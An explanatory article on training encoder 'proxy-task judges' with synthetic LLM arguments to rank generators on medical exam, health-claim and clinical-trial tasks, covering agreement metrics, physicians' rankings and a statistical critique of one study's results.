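# Training proxy-task judges on synthetic data to rank machine-generated arguments

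## Judges, proxy tasks and rankings

A proxy-task judge is a language model used to rank arguments by how useful they are. An argument here is any text that gives reasons or evidence for an answer or a claim, such as an explanation of why a diagnosis is correct. Researchers train the judge on a task with known answers, such as multiple-choice questions from a medical exam. They then give it arguments from several sources, one source at a time, and rank the sources by how often the judge answers correctly. Most of the sources are language models, usually called generators.

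The method is part of a larger effort to evaluate machine-written text without a person reading all of it. In its best-documented case, which is medical, De la Iglesia, Goenaga and colleagues (2025) report in *Ranking Over Scoring* that judges trained on machine-written explanations matched physicians' ranking of the sources more closely than judges trained on expert-written explanations did. The value of such a result depends on what the judge measures and on what it means for two rankings to agree.

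### Why arguments are hard to grade

The older automatic scores BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarization, count the words and short phrases that a text shares with a reference text. De la Iglesia and colleagues object that someone must first write the reference, which in medicine requires an expert, and that a sound argument scores low if it reasons differently from the reference. For example, two physicians can defend the same diagnosis well with hardly a word in common, one from the scan and the other from the course of the symptoms. The researchers add that human graders also struggle when several good arguments differ only subtly or when two bad ones are nonsensical in different ways.

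Human grading is still the standard, and it is expensive. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of human preferences between model responses in seven languages. Its annotators earned $25 an hour on average and needed 12 minutes per comparison, including written reasons on five criteria. That comes to $5 a comparison and roughly $11,000 for all 2,205 comparisons, most of them on questions that need no specialist knowledge. Physicians are harder to find and cost more.

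A cheaper substitute is the prompted judge, a general language model that researchers ask to score a text or pick the better of two. In the pairwise version, the model receives a question and two candidate responses and returns a verdict, sometimes with an explanation. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this version as the dominant one.

Prompted judges have three well-known biases, and Mikhailov and colleagues measured all of them on twelve models, most from 2024 and 2025. Judges tend to favour their own outputs. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related generator, the judge favoured its own model family by 5 to 11 percentage points. Judges also tend to favour longer responses, choosing them in 64.9% of comparisons, while people chose them in 60.2%. However, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that one model, Claude Sonnet 4,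 favoured concise text. Finally, judges tend to favour the response they see first. When shown each pair in both orders, they chose whichever response came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. The small models raise this average; for Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 2.2% and 1.1%.

### How a proxy-task judge works

Researchers can evaluate an argument by measuring how it affects the accuracy of a reader's answers, instead of asking for an opinion of it.

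1. Researchers choose a proxy task, meaning a set of questions with known answers, and split it into a training part and a test part.
2. They collect an argument for each question from every source they want to rank. One source may be the gold argument, the expert-written explanation that comes with some datasets.
3. They train the judge on the training part. Its input is a question together with one argument, and its target is the right answer.
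4. They run the finished judge on the test part once per source. The questions stay the same and only the arguments change.

Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th of $n$ test questions, $y_i$ for its known answer, $a_i^g$ for the argument that generator $g$ wrote for it, and $J$ for the judge. The score of the generator is

$$\text{score}(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,J(x_i, a_i^g) = y_i\,\right]$$

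The term in the sum is 1 when the judge's answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise, so a generator's score is the share of questions the judge answers correctly when given that generator's arguments. Sorting the generators by score gives the ranking.

Suppose there are three generators, A, B and C, and ten test questions.

| Arguments from | Questions the judge answers correctly | Score | Rank |
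|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 | 0.6 | 2 |
| C | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.5 | 3 |

B ranks above C, but the two differ on only five questions. The judge answers three of those correctly with B's arguments and two with C's, so one more correct answer with C's arguments would produce a tie. It also helps to know the judge's score without any argument. If it would get four questions right unaided, C's arguments have added one correct answer and B's two.

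A proxy-task judge learns to answer questions, and researchers infer a verdict on an argument from the judge's scores. The judge never receives such a verdict, in training or afterwards. The formula also doesn't refer to the quality of the reasoning. An argument gets its point whenever the judge ends on the right answer, even if it does so only because the text gives that answer away, a problem called label leakage.

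The judge also yields only one bit per argument on a single question, because its answer is either right or wrong. In the table, question 8 ranks B and C above A, while questions 1, 2 and 10 leave all three tied. The judge can therefore sort three explanations of one case into two groups at most, where a physician could put all three in order, unless researchers also look at how much probability the judge gave to the right answer.

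The medical judges are encoders. An encoder reads a whole text at once and turns it into a list of numbers, from which a small final layer computes a score for each permitted answer. It can classify text but not write it. A generative model, the kind behind chatbots, produces text one word-piece at a time, including its verdict. De la Iglesia and colleagues argue that an encoder avoids a judge's bias towards its own outputs. This is true in the strict sense, because an encoder generates no text. However, it may well answer better when an argument has the phrasing it met in training, and this can still bias it towards one generator's style. Encoders also often have short input limits. The medical one reads at most 512 word-pieces, which long arguments can exceed.

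### What "no human data" can mean

People provide three kinds of data for this process. They write arguments that a judge can learn from. They decide the answers $y_i$, as examiners do for an exam, or as reviewers do when they judge whether the evidence supports a health claim. They also rank arguments, which gives a ranking to compare with the judge's. A claim that a method needs little or no human data could refer to any of these.

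Synthetic training means training the judge on arguments written by language models instead of gold ones. This removes human-written arguments from the judge's input, though a few may still be needed to produce the synthetic ones. De la Iglesia and colleagues showed the generators one example argument per task. The rest of the human work remains. Answer labels are still needed to mark the judge's answers, and expert rankings are needed to test whether the judge can be trusted, though it can run without them. Bavaresco (2025) recommends checking a language-model judge against human annotations for the task at hand before using it.

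Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested whether a second model can check a judge's conclusions. They used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the responses of two anonymous models. The human votes gave a clear winner for 23 pairs of models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judges from different companies, each named that winner in 22 pairs. Both were wrong on the same remaining pair, so comparing them did not reveal the error. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven. Requiring a second judge to agree with Luna removed most of its errors but left only eight of the 23 pairs with any conclusion. Without human votes, a user could not have told which combination of judges was reliable.

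### Measuring agreement

Cohen's kappa compares two raters who sort the same items into categories. It corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Say two raters label 100 arguments as good or bad, each calls 90 of them good, and they agree on 86. Two people who each assigned 90 "good" labels at random would agree on about 82, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.22. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a language-model judge marked responses for rule violations. Raw agreement was almost the same, at 86.7%, but kappa was 0.71 because chance would have produced only about 54% agreement.

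People do not agree perfectly with each other either. Agreement between the human pairs in *EUDAIMONIA* was 0.76, and *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average of 0.80 between human annotators on 1,994 items. These figures are sensible benchmarks for a judge on the same material. Mikhailov and colleagues' five best judges had a kappa of 0.46 with one another but only 0.28 with people, which suggests that the models share errors that voting among them would not remove.

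Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for data that the simple form of kappa handles poorly, such as ratings by more than two people, ratings with gaps, or places in a ranking, where first against second is a smaller disagreement than first against fourth. It equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between raters on the same item and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. If two physicians' ratings of the same argument differ by 0.3 on average and random pairs of ratings differ by 1.0, alpha is 0.7. The medical study used alpha to measure agreement between its two physicians, which limits how much agreement one can expect from a machine.

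Kendall's tau measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. It is the number of pairs that both orderings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The orderings A, B, C and A, C, B agree on two pairs (A and B, A and C) and disagree on one (B and C), so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. Tau ranges from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones.

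Tau is a coarse measure when there are few generators. Four generators make only six pairs, so without ties tau moves in steps of one third. Four generators can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random ranking matches the experts' ranking exactly about 4% of the time and puts the same generator first one time in four.

The Friedman test checks whether the generators differ at all, a question that comes before how to rank them. The generators are ranked on each item, and each generator's ranks are then averaged. If three generators were equally good, their average ranks would all be near 2. Suppose that over ten items the averages are 1.2, 2.1 and 2.7. Randomly shuffled ranks would produce a spread at least that large about three times in a thousand, so the result is unlikely to be due to luck. Averages of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 would still give a first, second and third place, but a spread at least that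 large would occur by luck nine times in ten, so the order would be meaningless. A significant result shows only that some of the generators differ, not that every neighbouring pair in the ranking does.

### Agreement on systems and agreement on items

Kappa and alpha usually describe agreement on single items, while tau, in this field, usually describes agreement on the order of systems (here, the generators) after averaging over many items. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on the evaluation of search engines, reports both kappa and tau for that reason. Agreement can be high on single items and low on the order of systems, or the reverse.

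A judge can rank two systems in the same order as an expert while disagreeing with the expert on most questions. Suppose an expert compares systems A and B on ten questions and prefers A on questions 1 to 6 and B on 7 to 10, while a judge prefers B on questions 1 to 4 and A on 5 to 10. Both put A ahead by six to four, but they agree on only two questions, which is worse than chance (kappa is −0.67). The opposite can also happen. If an expert prefers A on 51 of 100 questions and B on the rest, and the judge differs on only three of those 51, they agree on 97% of the questions, but the judge puts B ahead by 52 to 48.

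How accurately a judge ranks systems depends on where its errors fall, as Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) explain in *JuStRank*. Errors spread evenly across systems tend to average out, while errors concentrated on one system move it up or down the ranking. They scored 63 systems with 48 judges. The best judge reached a tau of 0.83 with the human ranking, which means it ordered about one pair of systems in twelve incorrectly, and the judges that did better on single items were not always better at ranking systems. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) also found that tests on single items and tests on whole systems ranked candidate judges differently.

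Even so, Han and Kim's data suggest that weak agreement on items should not be ignored. Before collecting the verdicts, they predicted that low kappa would go along with a median tau above 0.8 for nine systems. Kappa was low, with a median of 0.22, but tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 with a median of 0.67. Haiku had a kappa of 0.27 and a tau of 0.89, with two of 36 pairs out of order. Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and 15 pairs out of order, which may be partly because it ran with its reasoning switched off. Some errors accumulated in one system's favour. Human votes ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while two newer Claude models, acting as judges, ranked it fourth.

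A proxy-task judge compares systems by their average scores, and its output on any one question is only right or wrong. Its ranking of systems can therefore match the physicians' average ranking even if the judge cannot pick the better of two explanations for a particular patient.

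## How the medical proxy-task judges were built and trained

De la Iglesia and colleagues trained judges for three medical tasks: answering exam questions, checking health claims, and deciding whether a clinical trial supports a statement. For each task, they took gold arguments from an existing dataset and generated synthetic ones with three language models. They then trained three kinds of judge, which differ in the arguments used to train them.

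### The three tasks

The questions come from the MIR, the exam that doctors in Spain take to enter specialist training. The Spanish Ministry of Health publishes them every year with the official answers. To help students prepare, the volunteer doctors of CasiMedicos write comments explaining why the options are right or wrong. Goenaga, Atutxa and colleagues (2023) turned these comments into a dataset in *Explanatory Argument Extraction of Correct Answers in Resident Medical Exams*. They kept the 575 questions that include a clinical case and marked the passage in each comment that explains the correct answer. Marking this set and a larger one from a private academy took about 160 hours. The medical study uses the explanation of the correct answer as its gold argument.

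Nearly all the study's exam accuracies are multiples of 1/119, so the test set must have had 119 questions. This matches the dataset's Hugging Face page, which lists 404 training, 56 validation and 119 test questions. A later release in four languages, Hugging Face's *Antidote CasiMedicos Dataset*, is slightly larger, with 622 questions, 125 of them for testing. The study's prompts and sample cases are in English. *CasiMedicos-Arg* (Sviridova, Yeginbergen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the English text is a machine translation that people then revised.

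The health claims come from HealthFC, a set of 750 questions from the public on topics such as nutrition and the immune system. According to *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (2024), medical experts checked them against clinical trials and systematic reviews. The experts marked 202 claims as supported and 125 as refuted, which leaves 423 without enough evidence either way. *Improving Health Question Answering with Reliable and Time-Aware Evidence Retrieval* (2024) gives 433 for the last group, but the total would then be 760. De la Iglesia and colleagues report using 742 of the claims, but their counts add up to 741.

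The test for this task had only 49 claims, far fewer than one would expect from these numbers. The accuracies are multiples of 1/49, and 49 is 15% of the 327 claims that are either supported or refuted. The researchers had removed the "not enough evidence" claims from the physicians' ranking because the physicians disagreed about them so much, and apparently removed them from the judges' test too. The judges could probably still answer "not enough evidence", because in several runs they got all 49 claims wrong on one of the control cases, which would be odd if they had only two possible answers.

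The third task uses NLI4CT, a dataset of statements about breast cancer trials. Each statement comes with a section of a trial report, and the judge must decide whether the section supports the statement (entailment) or contradicts it. The researchers used only the statements about a single trial, leaving out those that compare two. The gold argument is a set of lines copied from the report, so it contains evidence but no reasoning.

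One of these items also shows that human labels can be wrong. According to its statement, one group of patients had seven more cases of anaemia than the other, and one more case of a clotting disorder. The gold lines give seven cases of anaemia against two, and one case of the clotting disorder against none. The difference in anaemia is five, but the label is "entailment", so a judge that subtracted correctly would be marked wrong.

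### Generators and prompts

De la Iglesia and colleagues used three generators: OpenAI's May 2024 model GPT-4o; OpenBioLLM-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that its developers adapted to medicine; and Llama 3 70B, which the researchers tuned separately for each task. They stored the weights of both Llama-based models at 4-bit precision to save memory.

All three generators used the same settings. Each argument could have at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The temperature was 0.9, which makes likely tokens slightly more likely to be chosen. Top-p was 0.85, which limits each choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 85% of the probability. The models sample at random within these limits, so anyone who repeats the study will get different arguments.

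In the exam prompt, the researchers ask the generator to act as a medical student, choose the correct answer from five options and argue for it. They include one worked example, in which a 38-year-old patient is in a coma after a traffic accident and a brain scan shows small haemorrhages. The correct answer is severe diffuse axonal injury, and the example argument explains how the patient's condition and the scan fit this diagnosis. The prompt ends with the new case, its question and its options, and a request to argue for the correct answer "without mentioning the options".

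The researchers do not tell the generator which option is correct. If it picks a wrong one, it will argue for a wrong answer, so its score depends partly on how well it does on the exam. The researchers also ask the generator not to mention the options, but their worked example begins with one, "Diffuse axonal injury", so a generator that imitates the example will name the option it has chosen.

The prompt for health claims is simpler. The researchers ask the generator for an answer and the arguments behind it, and here the generator is supposed to state its verdict openly. Their one-sentence example answers whether a certain enzyme prevents hangovers, saying that this is unlikely and that no clinical studies exist.

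For clinical trials, the researchers ask each generator to copy the relevant lines from the report and add nothing. Generators that follow this instruction differ only in which lines they select. Their ranking on this task therefore depends on how well they find evidence, while their rankings on the other two tasks depend on how well they explain an answer.

### The three judges

All the judges start from EriBERTa, an encoder for Spanish and English clinical text that some of the same researchers introduced in 2023. De la Iglesia and colleagues justified this choice in their September 2024 preprint partly by noting that EriBERTa had not been exposed to the test datasets. The published version omits this reason.

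The judges receive different inputs in training:

| Judge | Exam questions | Health claims | Clinical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Case, question, options | Question | Statement, full section of the report |
| Expert-trained | Case, question, options, gold argument | Question, gold argument | Statement, gold evidence lines |
| LLM-trained | Case, question, options, synthetic argument | Question, synthetic argument | Statement, lines selected by a generator |

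The study's table of inputs also includes the correct answer. The answer must be the target the judge learns to predict, because a judge that could read it would have almost nothing to learn, and the baseline judge gets well under half of the exam questions right.

For the LLM-trained judge, the researchers made three mixtures of synthetic arguments and trained the judge three times on each. The reported score for each task is the average of these nine runs. The other two judges had three runs each on every task, for a total of 45 trained judges across the study.

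The researchers repeated the training, and the results varied considerably. Three judges trained on the same mixture answered 100, 90 and 88 of the 119 exam questions correctly when they read GPT-4o's arguments. If the researchers had trained only one judge, chance could have moved its score by several points.

The expert-trained judge is trained on gold arguments and is first given synthetic ones in the test, while the reverse is true of the LLM-trained judge. The LLM-trained judge ranks the same generators that supplied its training arguments, so the study does not show how well it would rank a new generator.

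The judges' training arguments also differ in reliability. Gold arguments are written to support the official answer, so the expert-trained judge can learn to pick whichever option the argument supports. Some synthetic arguments support a wrong option because the generators had to find the answer themselves, but the LLM-trained judge's target is still the official answer. This may teach it to compare the argument with the case instead of following the argument. If so, the advantage of synthetic training could come from the errors in the arguments as much as from their style. Training a judge only on synthetic arguments that reach the right answer would test this.

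The paper omits some details needed to rebuild the judges. It doesn't give the learning rate or the number of passes through the training data, or explain how the team handled inputs above EriBERTa's limit of 512 tokens. An argument of the maximum length would take up roughly half of that limit, leaving the rest for the case, the question and the options. The missing details may be in the team's public code. Ecosyste.ms' *ranking-over-scoring-coling-2025*, a catalogue entry for the code, describes a small Python repository that the team last updated in February 2025.

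### One exam question from start to finish

In one of the study's sample questions, a 45-year-old man has had surgery for chronic ulcers, in which the surgeons removed part of his stomach. Six weeks later he feels sick, sweaty and dizzy within half an hour of eating, with cramps and diarrhoea. The question is how to manage this at first. The options are:

1. the drug octreotide
2. specific dietary measures
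3. a benzodiazepine
4. a search for a neuroendocrine tumour
5. further surgery

The official answer is option 2.

The gold argument starts as a doctor's comment. The doctor writes that options 1, 2 and 5 all suit dumping syndrome, in which food leaves the stomach too quickly, but that the question is about initial management, so the answer seems to be 2. Comments like this are not unusual, and Sviridova and colleagues quote another doctor who concludes that the correct answer is 5 and then names the diagnosis.

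To "neutralize" the explanations, De la Iglesia and colleagues manually replaced the option numbers with the wording of the options. The edited comment ends by recommending "following specific dietary measures". A judge can no longer copy the number 2, but label leakage remains because it can match these words to the almost identical wording of option 2.

A generator receives the case, the question and the five options. The study doesn't include any of the resulting arguments, but a good one might read: "Symptoms that begin soon after meals, a few weeks after stomach surgery, suggest that food is reaching the bowel too fast. Small, frequent meals with little sugar usually help. Drugs and further surgery are for patients who do not improve."

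The judge reads this together with the case, the question and the options. In a typical classifier of this kind, the final layer gives each option $k$ a score $s_k$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{s_j}}$$

If the scores for the five options are 0.4, 2.1, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, option 2 has a probability of about 62%, so the judge picks it and the generator gets its point. The judge's weights stay fixed during the test, whereas in training the usual next step would be to compute the loss, $-\ln p_2$ (about 0.48 here), and adjust the weights to reduce it.

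Another generator might argue for octreotide and persuade the judge to choose option 1, which would earn it nothing. A third might give a careful, correct explanation that the judge fails to understand, and it would also earn nothing.

### The control cases

The researchers also tested the judges on inputs that are not proper arguments. A good judge should answer fewer questions correctly with these than with real arguments, which would put them at the bottom of the ranking. There are four:

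- No argument: the judge receives only the task itself.
- Label only: the judge receives the correct answer without any reasons for it.
- Noise: the judge receives a medical argument chosen at random from an unrelated item.
- Retrieved passages: the judge receives medical text on a related subject that does not argue for an answer.

To find the passages, the researchers searched WikiMed, a collection of medical texts, for the five documents closest in meaning to the item. They cut these into pieces of 300 characters, ranked the pieces with a second search model called ColBERTv2 and gave the judge the top three. They did not use this control for clinical trials, so they scored each judge on eight inputs for the first two tasks (four kinds of argument and four controls) and on seven for the third.

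The no-argument case tests the judges unequally. On exam questions and health claims, it exactly matches what the baseline judge read in training, whereas arguments are new to that judge. If the baseline judge does better without arguments, this may only mean that it works best on familiar input.

The label-only case has a different problem. The researchers expect a judge trained on arguments to do badly when given only the correct label, because the label comes without supporting reasons. However, they train the judge to give the correct answer, and the label is the most useful input for that task. The judge therefore passes this control only if it fails to use correct information. It may fail to use the label because it has learned to look for reasons, or just because it was not trained on inputs in this form.

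The label-only scores for exam questions are also the only accuracies that are multiples of 1/595 rather than 1/119. Since 595 is five times 119, the researchers may have run five versions of this input and averaged the results, though they describe only one.

### Is one human-written example enough?

People contributed more to the LLM-trained judge's training data than the one human-written argument per task that De la Iglesia and colleagues claim their method needs. The claim is true of the prompts.

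The ministry's examiners, the medical experts behind HealthFC and the annotators of NLI4CT supplied the answers to the training questions. The exam task alone used about 400 answers. The researchers didn't have to write these because exams already come with answers, but in a field without exams someone would have to write them.

The tuning of Llama 3 raises a more serious difficulty. The researchers tuned it on pairs of a question and a model reply, and print one pair from the exam task. The question is about a 52-year-old man with a bleeding ulcer. The reply grades the ulcer, recommends endoscopic treatment and at least 72 hours of intravenous acid-suppressing drugs, and adds in brackets that the drug "is usually omeprazole". It is short and informal, assumes the reader knows the grading system, and closely resembles the comments CasiMedicos doctors write for students.

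If it is one of those comments, Llama 3 learned to write arguments from doctors' explanations, possibly from all 404 in the training set. The researchers don't report how many pairs they used or who wrote the replies, so the number of human-written arguments behind the synthetic data is unknown. It could be one per task for GPT-4o and OpenBioLLM and several hundred for Llama 3.

| Human-made material | Baseline | Expert-trained | LLM-trained |
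|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the training questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gold arguments in the judge's input | No | Yes | No |
| Worked examples in the generators' prompts | No | No | One per task |
| Model replies for tuning Llama 3 | No | No | Probably doctors' explanations, number not reported |

The original training data of any of the three generators may also have included the exam material. The ministry publishes the questions and answers, and the doctors' comments are on a public website, with exams going back to 2011. This overlap could make the method look better on the MIR than it would on an exam that was not in any model's training data.

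Researchers could easily check the effect of the tuning by training a judge only on arguments from GPT-4o and OpenBioLLM and having it rank the same sources. If the ranking stayed the same, one example per task, plus the answers, would be enough. If it changed, they could repeat the comparison with an untuned Llama 3 in the mixture to see whether the doctors' explanations or simply the addition of a third generator caused the change.

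## How the medical judges' rankings compared with physicians'

De la Iglesia and colleagues conclude that, of the three judges, the LLM-trained one ranks arguments most like physicians do. Their published scores support part of this. Both trained judges agree with the physicians on the main points, while the baseline judge mostly does not. However, the LLM-trained judge's advantage over the expert-trained one depends on a handful of answers.

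### The physicians' rankings

Two clinicians ranked four arguments for each item: the gold argument and one from each generator. They used a scale from 1 to 5, reserved 5 for clearly incorrect arguments, and could give equally good arguments the same rank.

After a practice round, the physicians ranked five items per task so the researchers could measure their agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 on exam questions, 0.61 on health claims and 0.44 on clinical trials. They disagreed most about health claims labelled "not enough evidence". The researchers dropped these and measured agreement again on 14 new claims, where alpha was 0.73.

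The clinicians then independently ranked the arguments for 61 exam questions, 39 claims and 98 trial statements. The judges answered the full test sets of 119, 49 and 229 items, so the human and automatic rankings come from overlapping but different sets.

The differences between sources were significant on exams and claims under the Friedman test, but not on trials, where p was 0.561. Chance alone would produce a spread at least this large more than half the time. A small sample is unlikely to be the main reason, because the trials task had the most ranked items. More likely, the sources copied nearly the same lines from a report, which left little to rank. Either way, the physicians' order on trials is too uncertain to test a judge against.

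The researchers ran the same test on the judges' rankings but report the outcome only for the physicians' rankings. They also don't report whether the physicians knew which source wrote each argument.

### The judges' scores

The figures below are percentages averaged over all training runs. They are accuracies for exams and claims and micro F-scores for trials. A micro F-score normally equals accuracy when each item has one answer.

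| Task | Judge | Gold | GPT-4o | OpenBioLLM | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | Baseline | 37.3 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 35.0 |
| Exam | Expert-trained | 77.6 | 82.9 | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| Exam | LLM-trained | 72.6 | 78.9 | 66.9 | 65.0 |
| Claims | Baseline | 40.8 | 44.9 | 48.3 | 44.2 |
| Claims | Expert-trained | 53.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| Claims | LLM-trained | 25.9 | 42.9 | 40.8 | 49.4 |
| Trials | Baseline | 60.5 | 60.4 | 60.6 | 61.5 |
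| Trials | Expert-trained | 67.6 | 61.9 | 61.4 | 63.1 |
| Trials | LLM-trained | 57.3 | 58.2 | 54.7 | 60.6 |

The LLM-trained judge succeeded most clearly on claims, where its ranking matched the physicians' exactly: Llama 3, GPT-4o, OpenBioLLM, gold (Kendall's tau of 1). Tau was 0.33 for the expert-trained judge and 0 for the baseline.

On exams, the physicians and both trained judges ranked GPT-4o first among the generators. Both judges ranked gold second, but the physicians ranked it lower. The researchers therefore exclude gold and report that the LLM-trained judge matches the physicians' order of the three generators. They report a similar pattern on trials, with Llama 3 first.

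The comparison with physicians' rankings includes gold for claims but not for exams, which makes the LLM-trained judge look better than it would if the same rule applied to both. If gold is included for exams, the judge and the physicians disagree about where it ranks. The researchers call this a "slight discrepancy", but the judge's gap between gold and OpenBioLLM is about seven questions, three times its gap between OpenBioLLM and Llama 3.

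### Why physicians ranked gold arguments low

The physicians often preferred machine-written arguments to those written by experts. The researchers had expected the expert-trained judge to match physicians best, because experts wrote its training arguments. For exams, they attribute the physicians' preference to the expert arguments' intended readers. The doctors who wrote those arguments were addressing final-year students, who know the background and need only the details that settle the question, whereas a physician analysing a case wants more context.

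This fits Goenaga and colleagues' description of the style of the CasiMedicos comments as spontaneous and uneven, with no fixed structure and varying length, in contrast to the more orderly explanations of a commercial academy. The researchers may also have made the comments worse by editing them. They removed statements that identified the correct answer, and in the example about the patient with symptoms after stomach surgery, their rewording turned "Answers 1, 2 and 5" into a long list of treatments.

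That explanation doesn't apply to health claims, where the physicians ranked gold last. The gold arguments for those claims answer questions from the public and were not written for students. They can also be very cautious. One of the study's examples concerns whether filtering blue light from screens improves sleep. According to the gold argument, earlier studies found no noticeable difference, but they were of low quality and usually examined only a few people. The official label is "refuted", though a reader could reasonably conclude that there is not enough evidence. The physicians may have preferred arguments with clearer conclusions.

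The researchers also cite the low rank of the gold reference as a reason not to rely on BLEU and ROUGE, which score a text by its similarity to the reference. If physicians prefer other texts to the reference, a high score is not a sign of quality.

### How much could be luck?

The calculations below are not in the paper, but anyone can repeat them from its published scores. The first is the standard error, which estimates how much a score would vary if the researchers drew a different set of test questions. For a judge that answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, it is

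$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This is about 4 percentage points on exams, 7 on claims and 3 on trials. Averaging over several training runs does not reduce it, because every run is tested on the same questions.

Standard errors overstate the uncertainty of a comparison between two sources, because the judge answers the same questions with both. The comparison depends only on the questions it gets right with one source and wrong with the other. If the sources were equally helpful, each of these questions would be equally likely to favour either one. Five such questions would all favour the same source about 6% of the time, and six about 3%. A gap of fewer than six questions therefore cannot reach the usual 5% threshold, even if all of these questions favour the same source.

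The next table converts the gaps between neighbouring places into questions.

| Task | Judge | First over second | Second over third | Third over fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | Expert-trained | GPT-4o over gold: 6.3 | Gold over Llama 3: 14.0 | Llama 3 over OpenBioLLM: 1.0 |
| Exam | LLM-trained | GPT-4o over gold: 7.4 | Gold over OpenBioLLM: 6.9 | OpenBioLLM over Llama 3: 2.2 |
| Claims | Expert-trained | OpenBioLLM over Llama 3: 0.3 | Llama 3 over GPT-4o: 0.3 | GPT-4o over gold: 3.3 |
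| Claims | LLM-trained | Llama 3 over GPT-4o: 3.2 | GPT-4o over OpenBioLLM: 1.0 | OpenBioLLM over gold: 7.3 |

Only five of the twelve gaps are large enough that they could be statistically significant, and four of those would be significant only if nearly all the changed answers favoured one source.

The two trained judges disagree about places in the rankings that are among the least certain. On exams, they differ only in the order of OpenBioLLM and Llama 3. On claims, the expert-trained judge's top three sources are less than one question apart per run on average. Over three runs, it gave 90 correct answers out of 147 with OpenBioLLM's arguments, 89 with Llama 3's and 88 with GPT-4o's. All three tied in one run.

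On claims, the expert-trained judge would have matched the physicians' order exactly with three fewer correct answers for OpenBioLLM. On exams, it would have matched their order of the three generators with four more correct answers for OpenBioLLM. On trials, the two trained judges ranked the generators in the same order. The LLM-trained judge's whole advantage over the expert-trained one therefore comes from seven answers out of about 2,000.

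The LLM-trained judge's exact match on claims also depends on averaging. Only four of its nine runs reproduced the physicians' order, so a single judge trained this way would more likely than not have given a different ranking. A fifth run differed only by a tie between GPT-4o and OpenBioLLM. With one of the three training mixtures, the judge ranked OpenBioLLM above GPT-4o even after the researchers averaged that mixture's runs.

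Still, the agreement with physicians is probably not all luck. A judge that ranked at random would match the physicians on claims one time in 24 and on exams one time in six, so it would match them on both one time in 144. At least one of three such judges would do so about one time in 50. The real chance is somewhat higher, because the researchers could have compared the rankings in other ways, such as by including gold in the exam ranking. However, luck could plausibly explain the difference between the two trained judges.

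The most secure result is GPT-4o's lead over the other two generators on exams. It led by at least 14 questions with either trained judge and was ahead in all twelve of their training runs. Physicians also ranked it first. However, GPT-4o may have led because it chose the right option more often. That would also have affected the physicians' rankings, since they gave the worst rank to clearly incorrect arguments. Ranking the generators by their own exam accuracy, which needs no judge, would help check this. If that produced the same order, the exam ranking would not be evidence that the judge can assess explanations.

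### Does a better score mean a better ranking?

The researchers found that the LLM-trained judge's rankings were closer to the physicians' than the expert-trained judge's were. The expert-trained judge still had the higher average score over the four arguments on every task: 72.8% against 70.9% on exams, 58.7% against 39.7% on claims, and 63.5% against 57.7% on trials. The researchers conclude that the judge with the highest task score does not give the best ranking.

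They are right that, in principle, a judge can answer questions more accurately without ranking sources better. A judge that answered every question correctly regardless of the argument would have a perfect score but would rank all sources equally. On claims, the LLM-trained judge's scores for the four sources span 24 points and the expert-trained judge's only eight, so the weaker judge separates the sources more clearly. But the evidence for their conclusion is a ranking advantage of only seven answers.

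The judges' low scores on claims are a separate problem. If the 49 test claims have the same mix of supported and refuted claims as HealthFC as a whole, always answering "supported" would score about 61%. The expert-trained judge's best average is no better than that, at 61%, and the LLM-trained judge's is 49%.

The paper's summary of the scores also contains errors. Its averages for trials, 62.6% for the expert-trained judge and 58.0% for the LLM-trained one, do not match the averages of the detailed scores. It also lists each judge's best score on each task, and two of these nine scores come from control cases. The baseline judge's best exam score, 41.2%, belongs to unrelated arguments, but a note attributes it to gold. The LLM-trained judge's best score on trials, 61.1%, belongs to the bare label, but the note attributes it to Llama 3. These mistakes don't change the rankings, but the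 two wrong attributions hide the fact that these judges got their best scores on those tasks without a proper argument.

### The control cases

The last column counts the pairs of an argument and a control case in which the control case wrongly scored higher.

| Task | Judge | No argument | Label only | Unrelated argument | Retrieved passages | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
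| Exam | Baseline | 40.6 | 40.6 | 41.2 | 35.0 | 13 of 16, one tie |
| Exam | Expert-trained | 37.8 | 39.7 | 31.4 | 38.4 | 0 of 16 |
| Exam | LLM-trained | 34.5 | 35.9 | 33.8 | 38.4 | 0 of 16 |
| Claims | Baseline | 35.4 | 39.5 | 30.6 | 37.4 | 0 of 16 |
| Claims | Expert-trained | 46.3 | 0.7 | 13.6 | 56.5 | 1 of 16 |
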